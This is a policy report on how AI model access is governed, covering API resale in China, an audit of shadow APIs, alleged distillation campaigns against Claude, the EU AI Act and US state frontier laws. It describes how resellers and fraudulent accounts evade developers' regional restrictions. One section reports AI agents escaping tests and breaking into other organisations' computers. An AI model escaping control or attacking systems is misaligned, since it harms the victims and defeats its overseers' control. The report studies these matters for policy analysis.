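Suppose a Malaysian software company buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, builds an accounting assistant with it, and sells the assistant to a shop in Kuala Lumpur. Anthropic has a contract with Amazon, Amazon with the software company, and the software company with the shop. Anthropic's rule applies to the shop only if each contract along the way repeats it. Lawyers call terms that a buyer must pass on to its own customers *flow-down clauses*.

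In an arrangement like this, each party would typically have the following knowledge and powers.

| Party | Whom it can identify | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its direct customers, and marketplace customers if the cloud provider shares the information | Close a direct account, ask the cloud provider to act, or withdraw the model |
| Cloud marketplace | The business that pays the bill | Close that business's account |
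| Software company | The shops that subscribe | End a subscription |
| Shop | Its own staff | Decide who may use the assistant |

The software company is best placed to learn that a new client belongs to a Shenzhen retailer, but it has the least reason to ask, because it would lose a sale. Anthropic would see only an increase in traffic from Malaysia. Its 2025 announcement does not specify how far a deployer must look into who owns its clients.

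Cloud marketplaces have been a weak point. Chang (2026) writes in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Chinese companies, reportedly including Ant Group and ByteDance, were still reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services ten months after the rule took effect. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection. It also exchanges information with cloud providers, since banned customers may turn up on their platforms.

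A developer's strongest remedy is to close the account, which takes minutes and doesn't require a court. It could also sue for breach of contract, but only if it knows whom to sue and can collect from them. The government has fewer options because BIS has generally treated the remote use of software as outside export control. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Anthropic was asking Washington for help by June 2026. It had a particular reason to ask then because it was preparing to go public, and investors wanted to know how easily competitors could copy its models.

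Just Security argues that the government has an interest beyond protecting the companies, because capabilities copied from American models could reach China's military and intelligence services. That is a good reason for Congress to consider a law, but it does not give a developer's terms the force of law.

### How large the resale market is

Developers forbid customers to resell API keys, the codes that identify who is making a request, but resellers do it anyway. In China, these resellers are called "transfer stations". They pass many customers' requests to the developer through their own accounts, so the developer sees the resellers but not their customers.

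The best count of these services comes from the security company Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data. The number later passed 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so a developer or government could not remove most of the market by going to one host. Some of the rise to 80,000 may come from longer searching, so it does not show that the market grew eightfold.

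A server count is also a poor guide to the number of users. Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays hosted in the United States and found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August 2026, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Nobody knows whether these relays were typical, and one address can serve a single person or a whole office.

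Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not see the prompts or the answers and so could not confirm that anyone was copying the model. Ordinary use of a coding assistant could also produce a high ratio, because the assistant may send a large part of a program with every request and get back a few changed lines. Someone who wanted training data would care more about the answers, which were a small part of this traffic.

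Other evidence suggests that the business is fairly open:

- In one office building in Beijing's Haidian District, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.
- Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 resale services and found that 40 per cent accepted it. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American developers released new models, although the data cannot show why.
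- Some services charge as little as 10 per cent of the official price for Claude, according to research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab that Tom's Hardware reported.

Qian also found that resellers collect customers' prompts and Claude's answers, then sell them as training data. So a programmer who only wanted cheap help with code may supply material for a competing model.

### What the buyers get

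It is unclear what a reseller charging 10 per cent of the official price is delivering. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre for information security in Germany, tested services they call *shadow APIs*, which sell indirect access to a developer's models, get round its regional limits and don't disclose where their access comes from. The audit left out authorised cloud marketplaces and companies that openly route requests between developers.

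The researchers looked at 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through APIs, 21 had used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other published code for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found 17 services that 187 papers had relied on. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, and individuals with no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, so a developer would struggle to find someone to sue.

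Between September and December 2025, researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 pairings of service and model. The researchers sent the same questions three times to each service and to the official APIs.

They identified models by *fingerprinting*, which compares a model's answers to a chosen set of questions with the answers of known models. They also tested statistically whether a service's outputs came from the same distribution as the official model's.

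| Result | A | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose fingerprint did not match, of 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Statistical comparisons that found a difference, of 22 | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| Average loss of accuracy on mathematics and science (percentage points) | 9.81 | 2.64 | 6.46 |
| Average loss of accuracy on medicine and law (percentage points) | 16.96 | 15.71 | 14.75 |

Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time when the researchers tested it on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. At that rate, 24 honest cases would produce fewer than one false alarm on average (24 × 0.03 = 0.72). The audit found 11 failures, so most of them are probably real differences.

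In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so not every buyer got something worse. Either the method misidentified the model or the reseller sent requests to whatever model it had available. Service H's version of GPT-4o-mini looks more like a cheap substitute, because it matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

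At services A and E, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared from its fingerprint to be GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse, so the fingerprint probably detected a real difference but misidentified the substitute.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82 per cent on Google's own API to about 37 per cent. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three services agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, so they may share a supplier, but the audit could not establish that.

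Paying more may not protect buyers. A regression on the 24 cases found no link between price and lost accuracy. The researchers say the results "refute" a link, but 24 cases are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Safety tests of resold models were also unreliable. One method of tricking Gemini 2.5 Flash into harmful answers produced a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official model and about 0.67 on the resold versions. A researcher who used a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was. With GPT-5-mini, one resold version scored worse than OpenAI's own.

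The audit covers only three services, and the developers have since released newer models. But the basic problem comes from resale itself. OpenAI cannot identify the people using GPT-5 through a reseller, who in turn cannot confirm which model they are using. If the answer to a medical question is wrong, neither OpenAI nor the user can easily find out whether GPT-5 produced it.

### Campaigns to copy Claude

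*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. That campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June and involved almost 25,000 accounts, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

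| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies accused in February, but it accounted for less than 1 per cent of their exchanges.

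Dividing the Alibaba total by the number of accounts shows why this is hard to spot:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,152 exchanges an account.

That is about 26 requests a day over 45 days, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic says the signs appear only when hundreds of accounts send many thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill. The company says it used technical records to link the February campaigns to particular developers, tracing some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A false claim this specific would be embarrassing, but outsiders cannot check the records.

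On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the accusation in a joint advisory that named the four companies above and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

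None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*).

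The ministry had made much the same case in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out in a translation note that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it. The two positions are compatible but awkward to hold together. The charge of a double standard is also weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids the use in question. The ministry would have a point if an American company broke the licence of a Chinese model.

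### How much the copied answers help

American officials describe distillation as central to China's progress. The advisory called it the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

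Some researchers disagree, at least about Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation and to the model's own technical innovations. The commerce ministry also said that Chinese models sometimes come out so soon after American ones that there would be little time to copy them.

Neither side has published a measurement of how much such data improves a model, which would settle most of the argument. The volumes allow only a rough guess. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would come to about 29 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens of general text, so the copied answers would be well under 1 per cent of the total. But they would go into the later stages of training, which teach a model to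 reason, write code and use tools, and need far less data but of much higher quality. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on those skills. Distillation could therefore account for a large part of a model's performance in coding and very little of its general knowledge, and people who compare different abilities could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models. That would follow only if Chinese developers did nothing else. Anthropic itself says they have used Claude to grade their models' work and write practice tasks, and neither use limits their models to what Claude can do.

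Anthropic also uses distillation to defend chip controls. Critics say that strong Chinese models prove the controls have failed. Anthropic replies that these models depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones, and that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Anthropic is right that a developer needs chips to train on an American model's answers, although it needs almost none to collect them. But Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it supports export controls and competes with these developers, and it does not quantify "significant".

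### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

Defenders of ownership rules and account checks argue that a determined company will still get through, but will pay more and get less. But if resold Claude costs a tenth of the official price, Anthropic's checks have not made access expensive. The size of the campaigns does not support their argument either. Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring of 2026 was larger than the three from February combined, and it came after Anthropic had tightened its defences. However, Anthropic may have become better at finding such campaigns, in which case its counts would rise even if the activity didn't.

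The audit suggests that buyers of cheap access may not be getting the advertised model, so the low price weakens the argument less than it appears to. A developer that wants Claude's answers as training data cannot use those of a small substitute, so it must either test what it buys or run its own accounts and keep replacing the ones Anthropic closes. Both take time and money, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

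The checks probably work best against ordinary business use. A bank in Shanghai that wants to use Claude for customer service needs the model every day for years and needs to know which model it is getting, so it could hardly rely on a reseller that may lose its accounts overnight. A company collecting training data needs access for only a few weeks and keeps everything it has collected. Anthropic's rule is therefore weakest against the collection of training data, which is the use Anthropic has complained about most.

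Developers have therefore begun to consider changing their models' answers as well as checking customers. Anthropic is working on safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it has not shown that this is possible. The security agencies recommended a blunter approach, in which developers alter their responses to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay the full official price for worse answers and might never find out.

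## The EU AI Act: duties on the model maker and on those who build on the model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models sold in the EU, the products that other companies build on them and some of the ways customers use those products. It requires sellers to test their products and tell buyers about them. It does not restrict who may buy, so a Chinese-owned company in Munich can buy the same model as a German-owned one.

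The Act sets duties that continue well past the first sale, but most of those in force at the end of 2026 fall on model developers, because the EU has postponed the main duties for companies further down the chain. Many of the postponed duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the postponement took effect six days earlier.

### Providers and deployers

Suppose a software company in Lyon builds a recruitment assistant on an OpenAI model, and a supermarket chain uses the assistant to sort job applications. Under the Act, OpenAI is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, and the Lyon company is the provider of an *AI system*. Only the supermarket chain is a *deployer*, although the Lyon company also relies on a model it did not develop.

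A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and generates language, or images or video from text. At peak speed, 757 H100s would reach that total in about a day and a half. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if training it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

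### What the model's developer must do

Since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model has had to:

- document the model, including its training and testing, and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand it and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
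- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act requires model makers to inform the companies that build on their models, whereas US chip rules require sellers to collect information about their buyers. The Lyon company depends on that information because it cannot inspect a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. The duty is owed to companies that build AI systems, so the supermarket has no equivalent claim on OpenAI. Makers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models are in the Act's highest-risk class.

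The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is a model with *systemic risk*. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the classification, but under the guidelines it cannot argue that safeguards have made the model safe. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying system but had different safeguards, would therefore be classified alike.

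The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific measures. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. Both companies must still comply with the Act and, where they have not signed, show their compliance in some other way.

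### When a downstream firm becomes the provider

Many companies adapt a model before using it, commonly by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on their own data. The Act does not specify how much a company must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The Commission says the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

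For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the line is

(3 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ 3 = 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so a company that keeps the model the same size would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, a third of which is 5 trillion. If a bank fine-tuned the model once on a billion tokens of its own documents, or about 750 million words, it would use about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold.

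Developers often keep secret how much computing power they used to train a model. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the figure for the original model, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. The table shows how many H100s a modifier would need to reach each threshold in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

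| Original training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows the figure | H100s needed | Line if it does not | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 110 | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 11 |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | about 3,250 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 1,080 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 10,800 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 1,080 |

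The fallback has the odd result that a customer can take on a provider's duties because the developer has not disclosed the training compute. A company that uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to modify the model in the middle row is probably its provider if the developer has not disclosed that figure, but is not if the developer has.

To cross the threshold with the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> model, a modifier needs about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Perhaps a few dozen companies worldwide could spend that on changing someone else's model, and most of them build their own. The modifier would also need a model whose weights it can get, because the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important sign of who is doing the modifying. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model on its own servers at a customer's request, OpenAI may still be the modifier. Companies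 that heavily retrain a large open-weight model for one trade, such as programming, are the most likely to cross the threshold.

Many more firms could retrain smaller models, since 110 H100s is a modest number to rent. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But the retraining would still have to be on a large scale, and the Commission, which calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", says that few modifications currently qualify.

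A firm that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the firm must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

### Changing what the product is for

A company can also become the provider of a *high-risk AI system* without training a model. The Act uses this term for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. If the supermarket set up a general office chatbot to reject job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the original supplier may then have to help its customer comply with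 rules that the supplier had never expected to deal with.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to give that help by handing over the technical documentation needed to assess the system, disclosing its known limitations and failure modes, and allowing targeted access for testing. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider could avoid handing over documentation by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of service might be enough to leave the supermarket without it.

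Far more companies are likely to become providers by this route than by the one-third rule, because it requires a decision about use and almost no computing power. But the route has little practical effect until the high-risk duties begin.

### Selling into the EU from outside

The Act applies to a developer, wherever it is based, when it places a model on the EU market. Offering the model in the EU through an API, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot counts, even if it is free of charge. The guidelines also count some internal uses, such as running a model in a process that is essential to a service sold to others. Before placing a model on the market, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU, which keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign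 and tell the AI Office.

The harder case is a model that reaches the EU through another company. Suppose an American developer sells access to a software company in Toronto, which builds an accounting tool and sells it in Germany. Although the developer has sold nothing in the EU, the guidelines treat its model as placed on the EU market once the tool goes on sale there, and they treat the developer as the model's provider.

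The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including any use of its model in other companies' products for the EU. If the Toronto company then sells the tool in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. It has to document a model it did not train and summarise data it has never seen, and if the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, it must also assess the systemic risks. It probably could not do any of this without the developer's help. In effect, the guidelines give downstream firms a reason to respect the developer's exclusion.

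The Act deals with resale better than most US rules do, because the EU can act against whichever company sells the final product on its market. It works less well against a seller with no assets or staff in the EU. The Commission can restrict that seller's model or withdraw it from the market, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company based in Hangzhou, for example.

### The postponed timetable

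The EU proposed changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify its digital laws, and adopted them in June 2026. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* gives two practical reasons. Technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and some member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Act now takes effect in these stages:

| Date | What applies |
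|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; duties to disclose AI use and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring (previously August 2026) |
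| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The case for the delay is reasonable, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but the same argument could support another delay if the standards are late again. The delay does not affect model providers' duties, so for 16 months the Act will be closer to the American pattern of regulating a few upstream firms than lawmakers intended. Laws in California and New York go further and bind only frontier developers.

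### What deployers must do meanwhile

The postponement most benefits banks that use AI to score borrowers, employers that use it to screen applicants and schools that use it to grade students. From December 2027 they will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Some, including public bodies and these banks, must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it and send the results to a national authority. The Commission has published a draft form for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

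Most other deployers, such as an accountant who uses a chatbot to draft letters, will carry few duties even after that date.

Several duties already apply:

- **Banned uses.** No company may manipulate people in harmful ways with AI or exploit their vulnerabilities. An employer may not use it to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Deepfakes.** Deployers must disclose that realistic images, audio or video of this kind are artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.
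- **Emotion recognition and biometric sorting.** Where these are lawful, deployers must tell the people exposed to them.
- **Chatbots.** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.

The Act puts the chatbot rule on the chatbot's provider, although Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, describes it as a rule for deployers. A bank that builds a chatbot on a developer's model and offers it under its own name is the provider. A bank that buys a finished chatbot has to rely on its supplier to comply.

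The EU's data protection rules also apply to these uses, and the regulation amending the AI Act leaves them in force. They already restrict fully automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without any human involvement. A bank therefore still faces limits on how it scores borrowers, even where a duty under the AI Act has been postponed.

National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, so a French authority would oversee the Lyon company. The AI Office enforces them for systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a country has not named or funded its authority, its downstream firms are largely unsupervised, even where their duties are in force.

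### The first enforcement

The Commission started with the model makers. The AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

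The EU sent requests under the Act to more than 30 companies, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several of them were Chinese. One set of questions concerned safety, including outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Act lets the EU question Chinese companies about what they sell to Europeans, while the BIS rules govern what they may buy from Americans.

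The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after a summer in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions at three organisations. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

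It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of placing on the market, which requires someone to supply the model in the course of business. A model that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on sale in the EU, or went on sale later without an adequate risk assessment.

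On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order changes. It had not fined a model provider by early December, and it prefers to begin with informal talks, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

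### Complaints about missing information

The duty to inform downstream firms has received less attention than the escaped agents, although many more companies depend on it. Soares reported in July 2026 that an association of small firms had complained of silence. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A company that gets no answer can use a channel that the AI Office has opened for businesses building on general-purpose models, and the office promises to keep reports confidential (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

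Keeping complaints confidential may not protect the firms that make them. A developer that has ignored one persistent customer could easily guess who complained, and that customer may have no other supplier whose model works as well. Small firms therefore have reason to put up with poor documentation, so the number of complaints will probably understate the problem.

The requests about training data suggest that compliance is patchy. A year after the duty to publish a summary began, many companies still had not done so. Some of them may have had more time, because the Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Documentation that developers share privately with customers is much harder to check than the public summary.

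Missing information will be a bigger problem for downstream firms once the high-risk duties begin. The Lyon company will have to show that its recruitment assistant is accurate and does not discriminate unlawfully. The company can test the finished assistant, but if it finds a bias against older applicants, it may need the developer to explain whether the model is the cause.

### How much to ask of the model maker

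One argument for putting most duties on developers is that they know more about their models. OpenAI knows how it trained its model, and one good evaluation can serve every company that builds on it. Otherwise, thousands of small firms would repeat the work with less information and fewer skilled staff. Caputo adds that rules aimed at a few large developers place the burden on the companies best able to bear it rather than on users. Such rules are also easier to enforce, since the AI Office can write to 30 companies but not to every European business that uses a chatbot.

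Much of this depends on the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold picking out the right models. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were on course to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold stays the same, duties meant for a few exceptional models will apply to many ordinary ones, and the AI Office will have to divide its staff among more models.

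The threshold can miss capable products because a small model can improve with more computing power at run time. It can also miss them because, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a modest model can become a powerful agent once a company connects it to tools and a memory. That company would not be a model provider, because it had done no training, so its duties would depend entirely on whether its product counted as high-risk.

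A similar objection applies to the one-third rule. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and Ansari rates no enforcement mechanism inside the model as robust against fine-tuning. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a firm that did this to a 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model could stay thousands of times below the threshold. The European Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, would seem to cover such a firm, and the compute figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one-third, so a firm relying on it would not expect to count as a provider. A separate criterion for removing safeguards would cover such firms without affecting a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

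Supporters of stricter enforcement worry instead that the rules on developers rest largely on what developers say about themselves. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including how much computing power they used. The one-third rule depends on the same figure, so downstream firms would also benefit if the AI Office could check it and pass it on.

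The other option is to regulate downstream developers directly. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues, who would first try voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers. The postponement gives the EU until December 2027 to take roughly this approach, if the AI Office uses the time to make upstream developers answer their customers' questions.

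## California and New York: laws that bind only frontier developers

California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI place no duties on companies that build on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act does, though most of those duties start late. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

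### Who counts as a frontier developer

The two laws share their main definitions, because New York rewrote its act to match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version was too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

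The compute total includes later stages of training. If a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on its first training run and another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the laws apply.

A company can pass the first test long before the second. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, that costs

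32,500 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $140 million,

which a start-up could raise from investors before it had a single customer. The revenue test was once much lower. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, along with the removal of compulsory independent audits.

### What the laws require

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also report serious incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by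 helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Large developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they use, how they protect unreleased weights and how they use outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. The state does not set a required level of safety for models, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less in its framework.

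The two laws differ mostly in enforcement (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
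| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Filing on who owns the developer | None | Every two years |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None | Yes, for an office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger to the public. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

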